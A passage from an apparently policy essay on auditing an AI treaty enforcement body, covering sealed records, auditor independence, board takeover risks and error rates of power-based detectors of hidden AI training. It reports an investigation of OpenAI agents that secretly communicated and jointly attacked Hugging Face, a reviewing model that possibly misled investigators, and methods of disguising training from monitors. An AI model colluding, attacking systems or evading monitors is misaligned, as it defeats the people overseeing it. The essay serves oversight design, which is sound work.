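In the full design, each judge sends shares of their figures to the 12 regional appeals courts, and the figures stay secret unless all 12 courts are compromised. Frankle and colleagues simulated this with random data for 1,000 judges, slightly more than the federal courts have, and the courts' part of the calculation took under 20 seconds. More complex calculations, such as counting the courts that had issued more than ten orders for Google's data, took tens of minutes in the largest tests, which is acceptable for a report published once or twice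 a year.

### When the rule is secret too

The surveillance design assumes that the public knows the rules. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a scheme that lets an agency prove that its hidden records comply with a rule that is also hidden. The scheme also prevents officials from back-dating records and makes them account for deletions.

An enforcement body could commit to a secret alarm setting at the start of each month. After an alarm, it could prove that the meter reading was above the setting without publishing either number. This would prevent officials from picking a setting afterwards to fit a company they already wanted to investigate.

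Proof that officials followed a secret rule is worth little if the rule is unfair. The rule might set a lower alarm threshold for one country's data centres, and every alarm there would still come with a valid proof. The body could also prove facts about the rule itself, such as that it uses the same threshold for every state. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) develops tools for committing to hidden rules and later proving statements about them. Outsiders would still have to think of the right statement to ask for, so somebody independent needs to read the rule.

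No court or agency appears to have adopted either design. In August 2018 the surveillance team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*. Bitan, Canetti and colleagues later built a system that lets a defence expert check police claims about investigative software without revealing the software, but it is also a proof of concept. The mathematics is probably not the main obstacle, since the cryptocurrency Zcash already uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payment details. Courts and police may see little benefit in paying for a system whose main use is to expose their mistakes. A treaty could require such a system from the start, when the enforcement body would have no established practices to defend.

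### What an enforcement body could prove

A statement is a good candidate for proof if a computer could check it by reading the sealed fields.

| Statement | What the proof would compare |
|---|---|
| An authorised person signed the order | The signature with a public list of officials' keys, without showing whose key it was |
| The order expires within 90 days | The sealed start and end dates |
| The number of pause orders this quarter is under the cap | The types of all entries, including those still sealed |
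| No state received more than five orders | The sealed addressees |
| The official who approved the order did not carry out the inspection | Two sealed names |

Under the working rule on secrecy, an order's duration becomes public when the order takes effect, so a proof about its expiry date would be useful only until then. The proofs about names and addressees could be useful for up to a year.

People who can open the case file must judge whether the evidence was sound and the action proportionate, because no proof could show either. Software cannot tell whether an inspector really checked the cooling system, and somebody has to weigh three lost weeks of work against the danger of a hidden project.

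Joint totals would be less useful to the body than to the courts, because a single organisation can count its own orders. They would help more with records spread among parties who distrust each other or fear exposure. For example, companies could jointly calculate how many orders they had received, without any of them admitting it had received one. If the total was five and the log showed three, at least one count would be wrong, and the audit board would have good reason to look for unlogged orders.

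### False documents, small numbers and timing

Like the log, a commitment can preserve a false document as well as a true one, so inspectors who never looked at the cooling system could seal a report saying they had inspected it. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that records match events, and they rely partly on the parties to report each other. For example, a company can see when the request it received differs from the one on the ledger. But if the agency and the company collude, they can post nothing, or post false records that agree with each other.

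Officials could also seal two reports, one that rules out innocent causes and one that does not, and later open whichever looks better. To prevent this, the log should accept only one commitment for each field of an entry, and the body should have to open every commitment.

Totals can reveal individual cases when the numbers are small. If two states learn that together they received one order, the state that received none knows the other was the target. The invented year had only three orders, so almost any breakdown by state would identify someone. The 60 inquiries would be safer to break down, perhaps with states grouped until each figure reached at least five. Frankle and colleagues also warn against publishing totals too often, because readers could match a change in the total to a particular case.

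The timing of a log entry can reveal an action even if the content stays hidden. In a quiet district, news that a judge has approved surveillance may be enough to alert a gang, so Frankle and colleagues suggest letting judges sign as an unnamed member of a group of courts. An enforcement body has no such group to sign with. It could instead post a sealed entry every 15 minutes, even when nothing had happened. Most entries would be blank, but an operator watching the log would see 96 a day and could not tell which were real. The blank entries would be unsealed on the same schedule as the real ones, and software could then filter them out.

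### If the body refuses to open an entry

The mathematics guarantees that a commitment opens in only one way, but it cannot make anyone open it. When VulnCheck wrote about Anthropic's ledger, 168 findings were approaching a 90-day deadline, and it called their disclosure "the real test". Under the surveillance design, a court's refusal to release an order would itself become public, as MIT News explains. Publicity alone is probably too weak a penalty for an enforcement body, because its officials might prefer a few days of criticism to releasing a document that proves them wrong. The treaty needs a rule with consequences:

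> If the seal on a field expires without a valid renewal, a valid opening must appear within 48 hours. Otherwise, the order lapses, the body may not reissue it on the same evidence, and every reviewer must assume that the missing content was unfavourable to the body.

The assumption about the missing content is the most important part. In the invented case, the body lifted the pause order nine days before the 30-day seal expired, so no order was left to lapse. If the body refused to reveal the alarm setting once the seal expired, a reviewer would have to assume that the meter reading had never exceeded it.

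Officials might say they had lost the random number. To rule out that excuse, the body should have to prove that it knows the text and the random number behind each commitment when it makes the entry. This is the simplest of the proofs that Frankle and colleagues tested. The proof could also help in court. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (2022) argues that the US government can compel someone to open a commitment if it has the commitment and knows that the person can open it.

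A better safeguard is to give the outside custodian the random numbers along with the text. The custodian would check both against the commitments before the order takes effect, and could later open the commitments without the body's cooperation. But a saboteur at the custodian could destroy the files to make a lawful order lapse. Splitting the files among three custodians after the check would reduce that risk, because any two could restore them, and no custodian could read them alone.

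## Choosing, rotating and protecting the audit board

The rules so far give the audit board a say over the enforcement body's secrets, records and triggers. A board loyal to the body, or to one powerful state, could approve every seal and certify every record, so it matters who picks, pays and can remove its members.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditor independence took place among factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 a court order has required heavily polluting plants there to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. Plants and auditors said that, even with these rules, a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, while a thorough audit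 cost 20,000 to 40,000. Many auditors probably took few of the required measurements.

In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the state regulator, randomly assigning 233 of 473 plants to it (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013). For those plants, the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and sent experts from other institutions to repeat a random 20 per cent of the visits. In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on the auditor's accuracy.

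Under the old system, auditors placed 73 per cent of their soot and dust readings just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), but re-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Under the new system, the figures were 39 and 14 per cent respectively. The reform therefore removed about half of the suspicious excess in the auditors' readings, cutting it from 54 percentage points to 25.

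The plants also polluted less. Organic pollution in their wastewater fell from about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150. Soot and dust fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, though the limit was 150. The extra auditing cost about $580 per plant per year.

The experiment changed the assignment, the payment and the re-checks together, so nobody can say which change mattered most. In a parallel test, the researchers more than doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator issued many more citations, but pollution did not fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that several more steps had to follow an inspection before a plant faced a real penalty.

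### What carries over to a treaty

Under a treaty, the enforcement body is the one being audited, so it should neither choose nor pay its auditors. Random assignment can also be used here, even though there is only one body to audit, because the board can draw lots for who reviews each case. Suppose three of the board's nine members secretly favour one state. A panel of three drawn at random has a 23 per cent chance of including at least two of them, a majority. Suppose also that a second panel, drawn from the other six members, repeats a random fifth of the reviews. If at least two of the three sat on the first panel, at most one could sit on the second. They could still win some votes, but they would risk exposure each time.

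The re-checks carry over less completely. In Gujarat an expert could take another sample from the same chimney, typically six days after the audit, and compare the two results. A second panel can check a meter reading against the case file in the same way, but it can't measure whether a three-week pause was proportionate, and two honest panels might disagree about that. Gujarat also had a regulator above both the plants and the auditors. An international enforcement body has no such regulator above it, so the treaty itself has to protect the board.

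### Nominations, vetoes and skills

If the Executive Council in MIRI's draft chose the board, the states that approve inspections and recommend force would be choosing their own auditor. If only a quorum attended, six of them could fill every seat. The Conference of the Parties, where every member state has a vote, would be a better body to choose the board, but governments would still tend to nominate loyal diplomats.

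Alternatively, national audit offices, academies of science and international courts could nominate four people for each vacant seat. The United States and China could each strike out one name without giving a reason. At least two would remain, and the Conference would elect one as the member and keep another as a reserve. If it failed to vote within 60 days, a lottery would decide. The strikes are a concession to the two states whose secrets the board would read most often. A full veto would be much more dangerous, because a state could use it repeatedly to keep a seat empty.

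Nine seats are enough to cover the necessary skills. The board might have two people who have built or tested advanced AI models, two engineers who understand chips and data-centre power and cooling, a statistician, a cryptographer, a judge, a public auditor and a former arms inspector. In the invented case of the mistaken pause order, the engineers would have been the most useful members, because a board of lawyers could have confirmed that the order was properly signed without thinking to ask about back-up cooling.

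### How long a takeover would take

Suppose each of the nine members serves a single six-year term, and the Conference replaces three of them every two years. (Members of the first board would need terms of two, four and six years to start the cycle.) Now suppose a hostile group of states, starting with no allies on the board, wins a lasting majority in the Conference and always elects people who will do what it wants.

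| Seats the group controls | If it wins its majority just before an election | If it wins its majority just after one |
|---|---|---|
| Three | At once | After 2 years |
| Six, enough to win any vote | After 2 years | After 4 years |
| All nine | After 4 years | After 6 years |

The group therefore needs between two and four years to take control, which is long enough for other states to notice and for the existing members to publish what they know. But the time depends on how much support the group already has on the board. If two of the six members who stay on already favour it, the first election gives it five seats and control of the board.

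Replacing one member every eight months would narrow the range. The fifth seat would then come up after 32 to 40 months, so a group would gain less from lucky timing. However, election campaigning would be almost continuous.

A simpler protection is to let any three members publish a report. With five seats, a hostile group could outvote the other members, but it would need seven to stop them from publishing. Winning seven would take a third election, by which time at least four years would have passed.

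Single terms also free members from having to please the electors to win reappointment, a temptation that could be strong in the last year of a term. Members could be tempted to please future employers in the same way, so for two years after leaving they should not work for the enforcement body, for an AI company it regulates or for a government department that deals with it. Few people could afford this without pay, so the treaty should provide for them to be paid during those two years. With three members leaving every two years, three former members would be receiving this pay at any time.

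### What rotation costs

Gujarat gives little support to the idea that rotation alone keeps auditors honest. Auditors there were misreporting on a large scale even though the state already had its three-year limit. A plant that lost one obliging auditor could hire another.

The evidence on rotating company auditors is mixed. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new firms, which knew less about the companies, worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year, yet the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. In China, the individual partner in charge of the audit must change. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors there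 demanded more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. People seem to be more careful when they know someone else will soon open their files.

These results can be reconciled, because a departing audit firm takes its staff and working knowledge with it, whereas a new partner at the same firm inherits both. An audit board should therefore rotate its members but keep a permanent staff. Long-serving staff could end up running the board, however, because they know its work better than the members do. Moving staff between types of case every few years would reduce this risk a little.

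Staggering also limits the loss of experience among the members. If a new member needs two years to become fully useful, a third of the board is always learning. If all nine left together, the whole board would be learning for two years out of every six. A three-year learning period, closer to the Italian finding, would be more awkward, because six of the nine would still be learning in the year after each election.

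The United Nations has used a similar pattern since 2002. Its Board of Auditors, which examines the organisation's accounts and management, has three members, each the head of a national audit office. The General Assembly elects them for single terms of six years, and one seat changes every two years. Members bring auditors from their own offices, so the UN gets experienced teams immediately.

Under the UN's financial regulations, a member of the Board of Auditors who loses their national post also loses the UN seat, which passes to their successor at home. A government that can replace its own auditor-general can therefore change the UN's auditor as well. To avoid this, members of an AI audit board should sit as individuals. They would lose the ready-made teams that national audit offices provide, but few of those offices have staff who can examine a training run.

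### How to disable a board

A government can stop a board from working without holding a majority on it. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board checks whether counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy. According to The Record, it should have five members from both parties, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. On 21 January 2025 the White House asked two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. President Trump fired them when they refused, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained.

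Without a quorum the board could not open or close a project, though its staff could continue approved work. The remaining member, Beth Williams, insisted that the board was still "open for business" and had lacked a quorum several times before, according to Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*. Outsiders had more reason to be concerned. LeBlanc pointed out in a discussion published by Just Security that an agreement letting companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reporting.

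The courts were slow, and their rulings changed. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful and ordered the two members reinstated. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order. The two men argued that Congress had given members fixed, staggered terms and deleted a phrase saying they served at the President's "pleasure", according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). In October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

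The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, ending a ninety-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). According to *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026), Trump had also removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission by 10 July. In November, 22 months after the privacy board lost its quorum, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to defend the board.

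A serious argument against protecting officials from dismissal is that they may be lazy, biased or wrong, and voters cannot punish them. Caputo reads *Slaughter* partly as an attempt to make clear who is responsible for what the government does. The argument is weaker for auditors, because their job is to criticise the people who could otherwise dismiss them. But an audit board still needs a way to remove a member who takes bribes or leaks secrets.

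International officials are also vulnerable to dismissal. In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its Director-General, José Bustani, in a vote that the United States had called for. The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful in July 2003 and awarded him compensation, but by then a successor had taken his post.

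In both episodes the removal took effect first and the judges considered it afterwards. A treaty should reverse that order:

- Only an independent tribunal can remove a member, and only for proven misconduct or incapacity.
- The member stays in office until the tribunal rules, but in urgent cases the tribunal can suspend access to secrets.
- The reserve elected with the member fills any vacancy for the rest of the term.
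- A quorum is a majority of the members in office, so vacancies cannot stop the board.
- If fewer than three members remain, the staff can still open reviews and publish finished reports.

The working rule on secrecy gives the board some extra protection. Only the board can extend a seal beyond 30 days, so a state that disabled it would soon cause the body's sealed files to become public. Informants' names would need an exception, because otherwise a hostile state could disable the board to expose them.

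### Money and clearance

Control over the board's budget can undermine its independence as effectively as dismissing its members, though more slowly. A board that has to ask the Director-General for money will hesitate to embarrass the Director-General. Gujarat's central fund suggests a better model, in which member states pay a fixed share of their contributions directly into an account that only the board controls. The treaty could set the share for six years at a time and require a reserve worth one year's spending, since states often pay late.

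Governments can also control a board through security clearance. If each government decides which members may read its secrets, it can exclude a critic by leaving the application unanswered. The treaty could instead have a joint vetting office decide within 90 days, with clearance granted automatically if it missed the deadline. A state that supplied intelligence could ask that particular members not see it, but at least three members, including one from outside that state's alliances, would have to read it before the enforcement body could use it. Some intelligence services would still refuse to share their evidence on these terms.

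### What METR could see at OpenAI

In late July and August 2026 OpenAI let three outsiders examine how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They were investigating a company, not a regulator, but their published terms show in unusual detail what auditors gain and lose when they rely on the audited organisation for access.

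*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' six days on OpenAI's premises. The company gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and private reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and time with nine researchers. The investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 joined the attack.

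The investigators had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, and the company chose the period they would examine. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI's infrastructure suffered further intrusions after the period ended. The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had barred its own researchers from using that model too.

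OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators wrote down the gaps this left, and the company invited them back twice. On the last visit it provided 1,196 records, selected by a much simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. An audit board could do the same by picking alarms at random from the raw meter data and checking that each one has a log entry and a case file.

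OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. For example, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the private version had more than a hundred. In return, the published report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so. An audit board should include the same kind of statement in its reports. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

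Some readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected strongly in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more trustworthy, but an audit board's legal powers should remove the pressure they describe.

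| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | What an audit board would need |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed with the company | Any question about the body's records, triggers or decisions |
| Period | Chosen by the company | No limit |
| Data | Supplied on request | Permanent access to raw meter data and case files |
| The system at fault | No access to the main model | The right to run and test every detector |
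| Time | Six days | As long as a case requires |
| Costs | About $400,000 in credits from the company | The board's own fund |
| Publication | Company could remove non-public information | Board decides after hearing objections |

The board's right to publish needs a procedure for objections, because the board will sometimes misjudge what is dangerous to publish. The body could have ten days to object to a passage on one of the listed grounds for secrecy. The board would then rule on the objections, publish the report, and state how many passages it had withheld and why. If the body does not reply in time, the board should still publish the report.

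### Advisers and auditors

The European Union's scientific panel can alert the AI Office to concerns about general-purpose models, so it might look like an existing audit board for an AI enforcer. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's most strictly regulated class. The panel must give reasons for the alert, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate.

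The panel's members must be independent of AI providers, but the Commission selects them, as Marcelin notes, and their main task is to advise the Office. Article 90 provides for alerts about dangerous models, but not about cases in which the Office has wrongly accused a company or ignored a complaint. The panel therefore informs the Office but was never meant to check its conduct. A treaty could still borrow the reasoned alert and require the enforcement body to answer each one publicly within, say, 14 days.

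Most other proposals concern audits of AI companies. IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an announcement by an international panel of researchers, called for independent, highly qualified auditors with full access to models and data, and for public findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposed in July 2026 that companies log cases of misbehaviour by their agents. Independent researchers would investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

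*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues for a permanent board that keeps revising how auditors work. It argues that a fixed checklist soon becomes useless, because a standard written for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been inadequate by the end of 2023. It also calls for auditors to examine how a company builds a system as well as the finished product. Both points apply to an enforcement body, because its detectors will change as chips do, and an order that looks correct may come from a process in which nobody was free to disagree.

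*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal that most directly challenges an audit board, because by its standard a board that can only write reports has no control. The paper observes that outside evaluators of AI companies can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, and it proposes a supervisor with authority to stop a system. It would not count that authority as real until somebody had used it or tested it under independent observation.

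Giving an audit board the same power over every enforcement action would be risky, since five members could protect a violator by blocking an inspection. It seems safer to let the board force the body to reconsider orders already in effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest a good way to measure whether oversight works, by counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. If the board questioned 40 decisions in a year and the body changed none of them, either those decisions were remarkably good or the body was ignoring the board.

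### Finding people without ties

Most of the people who best understand advanced AI either have worked for the companies that build it or depend on those companies for access, money or computing. Others work for governments that would be parties to the treaty. Even disclosed ties can be hard to judge, and some stay hidden. Manheim and colleagues cite FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had secret access to the questions and many of the answers while outsiders were using the results to compare models.

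Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. This access should train more people who know how the systems work, but some of these evaluators may have spent years inside one company and have friends there.

The shortage affects only two of the nine board seats in the example, because the others don't require experience with advanced models. Filling those two seats would take two qualified people every six years, plus two reserves. Statisticians, judges, power engineers and cryptographers with no connection to AI companies are much easier to find. For the two seats that require experience with advanced models, the treaty could allow former employees who left at least two years earlier and have sold their shares, and exclude them from cases about their old employer. It would make sense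 to choose people from different companies and countries, so that any remaining loyalties are not to the same company or country.

A longer gap between leaving a laboratory and joining the board would make members more independent, but their technical knowledge would be less current. Somebody who left a laboratory in 2024 might join the board in 2026 and still be serving in 2032, when their laboratory experience would be eight years old. To make up for this, the board could hire specialists on two-year contracts to advise on methods, without giving them a vote.

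Finding staff will be harder, because the board might need dozens of people and AI companies pay far more than public bodies. AI models can do some of the work, but using them creates other conflicts of interest. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read themselves, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. An audit board should run at least two models from unrelated developers on its own computers, give both the same files, and have people read the passages on which the models disagree. This comparison will not reveal errors that both models make, so staff would also have to read a random sample of the files themselves.

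## Measuring how often triggers miss violations or accuse the innocent

Most enforcement actions begin with a trigger, so the audit board needs to know how often each trigger is wrong. False alarms are fairly easy to notice because the companies involved usually complain. Missed violations leave no complaints or case files, so officials who judge their triggers by their own files will probably overestimate how accurate the triggers are.

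### Four outcomes and three rates

Each time a trigger checks a site, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Violation under way | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Trigger stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Sensitivity, calculated from the left-hand column of the table, is the share of real violations on which the trigger fires. The false-positive rate, calculated from the right-hand column, is the share of compliant cases, or of compliant observation periods such as days, on which it fires. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real violations. It is calculated from the top row, so it also depends on how common violations are.

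Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide when violations are rare. If one site in 1,000 is cheating, a trigger that never fires is 99.9 per cent accurate.

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose engineers test the power meter from the invented pause-order case on 1,000 compliant months and 20 months in which they know hidden chips were running.

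| Threshold | Violations detected | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 megawatts | 18 of 20 | 60 of 1,000 | 90% | 6% | 23% |
| 0.9 megawatts | 14 of 20 | 15 of 1,000 | 70% | 1.5% | 48% |
| 1.0 megawatts | 8 of 20 | 4 of 1,000 | 40% | 0.4% | 67% |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1.0 megawatts removes 56 false alarms but loses 10 of the 18 correct alarms. Reducing both errors at once requires a better detector. With the same detector, the best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms than a cloud company worried about annoying its customers.

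A meter that measures total power can also miss hidden work, because a chip can do very different amounts of arithmetic with the same energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They fitted in hidden work worth up to 41 per cent of a chip's declared capacity while using no more energy than a run with no hidden work. No threshold would fix this, so newer detectors measure how power use changes from moment to moment.

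### Four detectors of hidden training

MIRI's draft restricts training but leaves operators fairly free to run finished models, which is called inference. A detector therefore has to distinguish training from inference. In both, the chips calculate a model's output. In training, they also work out how to correct the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as calculating the output, and then update it. Repeating this cycle many thousands of times leaves a pattern in the power supply, which four studies published between June and November 2026 tried to detect.

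In June, Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to detect AI training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and improving the classifier against them. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. It had the most difficulty with unfamiliar disguises designed by an evader who had studied an earlier version of it. Rahman and Tajdari tested only single machines with at most eight chips. They also assumed that operators cannot falsify the readings, and ensuring this would require tamper-proof hardware.

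Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables so that they didn't have to rely on the chip's own readings. Their September study used one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 AI models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, and another 680 of disguised training. Their classifier did badly on one of the four disguises until they added a special rule for it. They tuned the rule until it caused no false alarms on one set of recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back. An audit board should be suspicious of any error rate that engineers measured on the data they used for tuning.

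The October study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), simulated a whole data centre. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging results. The study's detector looks for this rhythm in the building's total power use and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. Only one of eight methods of disguising training often defeated the detector. In small-scale training, the strongest form of that disguise needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. The detector found only a third of undisguised runs when the meter took one reading a second instead of two or more.

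In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach on one H200 chip. The monitor learns the pattern of electric current that the chip draws during the operator's declared work, and raises an alarm at anything else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had proposed recording such signatures, but expected that it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from its power use if a determined state tried to hide it. Kimpson's monitor needs no examples of forbidden work, which helps when the next disguise is unknown. However, an alarm shows only that the work is undeclared. When the chip was doing undeclared computing unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time.

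| | Basis | Ordinary training detected | Hardest disguised training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June | Real chips, up to eight at a time | 98.9% | 43–87% | 3.06% of other work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September | One real chip | 94–100% | 48–88%; at least 98% with the special rule | Accuracy 97%, counting both kinds of error |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October | Simulation | At least 96% of five-minute periods | 27% of five-minute periods; 87% of runs within a day | 1% of five-minute periods; about 0.1% of days |
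| Kimpson, November | One real chip, 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | At least 99.9% of five-second periods | One in 8.8 hours of declared work |

These rows are not a ranking of the detectors, because each study used different workloads and disguises. Kimpson's disguises, for example, did not adapt to the monitor, and his AI model was tiny by current standards. Nobody has yet published a test in a real data centre whose operator was trying to evade detection.

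The June results also show that a detector's sensitivity depends on which cases it has learned about. Against the hardest disguises, the same method detected every case it had learned about but as few as 43 per cent of those it had not. Real violators would choose whatever they thought the body could not yet recognise, so average laboratory results are probably too optimistic.

### Why most alarms would be false

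Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of their classifier's alarms were correct. That figure would be lower in the field, because more than half of their recordings were of training. If hidden training were under way in only one recording in 1,000, and the classifier had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, only about 3 per cent of alarms would be correct, because there would be far more innocent recordings to set off false alarms.

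Suppose an enforcement body watches 200 data centres for 90 days, which makes 18,000 site-days. It uses a detector like the October one and restarts the test each day, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent a day. Compliant sites would set off about 18 false alarms over the quarter. If there is also one violation, which lasts a day, and the detector has an 87 per cent chance of finding it, the predictive value (the share of alarms that are real) would be 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 18), or 4.6 per cent.

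A compliant data centre would have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter and a 31 per cent chance in a year. Within a few years, most honest operators would have come under suspicion at least once.

The 0.1 per cent false alarm rate is also uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues aimed for that rate and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, or 0.15 per cent. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 0.05 to 0.44 per cent, which would mean 9 to 79 false alarms a quarter at the 200 sites. The rate could be higher in a real building than in the simulation, because the detector can be set off by a chip's own power controls or by harmless work with a regular rhythm, such as running a model on a large batch of stored requests.

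The body could instead run one continuous test at each site for the whole quarter. Kimpson and colleagues' method would keep the chance of a false alarm during the quarter at or below 0.1 per cent, if real conditions matched its assumptions. But every innocent day would count in the operator's favour, so if a violation began in the tenth week, the evidence of it would have to outweigh nine weeks of compliance before the test raised an alarm.

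A large training run would usually last for weeks, giving the detector enough time to find most runs. But 26 of the 200 simulated runs with the strongest disguise escaped detection on the first day, and the method would probably never have flagged 25 of them, however long monitoring continued. The 87 per cent chance of detection on the first day therefore does not apply again each day to the runs that were missed.

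A second, independent check helps more. Suppose inspectors compare the site's workload records with its power use after each alarm, and that they recognise 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly flag 5 per cent of compliant sites. On average, about 0.9 of the 18 false alarms would remain, along with 0.78 real ones. The predictive value, or the share of alarms that are real, would rise from 4.6 to about 47 per cent. An official who stopped every run that failed both checks would still be wrong slightly more than half the time.

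A trigger with a low predictive value can still be useful. It could be worth sending 18 extra requests for records a quarter if they helped the body find one secret training run. An alarm does not prove a violation, so, like conditional intelligence, it should justify an investigation but not a punishment. Inspectors would also have to rule out the common innocent causes before the body could order a pause. In the invented case, nobody checked the cooling system in the three days between the alarm and the pause order.

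### One chip, then ten thousand

Kimpson's November monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. If the body separately monitored each chip in a data centre of 10,000, the same rate would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour, or 27,000 a day, which is more than any inspectorate could investigate.

The estimate rests on a single alarm, and the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. It generated text for the remaining half hour, and the monitor raised no alarm in that time. Kimpson calculates that, with so little data, the true rate during text generation could be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour. For 10,000 chips, that would be 63,000 alarms an hour.

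The body could respond to fewer false alarms by acting only when several neighbouring chips are in alarm together, since large training runs need many chips at once. Kimpson estimates that idle chips are in alarm up to 0.1 per cent of the time. If every compliant chip were in alarm that often, and independently of the others, the chance that at least three in a group of 16 were in alarm at a given moment would be less than one in a million. But the alarms would not be fully independent, because a software update or a cooling fault can affect a whole hall. Kimpson has not tested groups of chips, so the body would have to measure how often compliant chips are in alarm together.

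False-positive rates can also change over time. In one of Kimpson's experiments, a monitor using a reference recorded on a single day flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that day's run and 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. When he used recordings from several days, the main monitor flagged 0.6 per cent of text generation on the test day. A body that measured its false-positive rate only once, in the week it installed the meters, would probably get a misleading figure.

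### Searching among sites nobody declared

Monitors inside declared data centres can't detect activity in an undeclared warehouse. To find such a warehouse, an enforcement body has to search among all the other buildings in a country, nearly all of which contain no violation.

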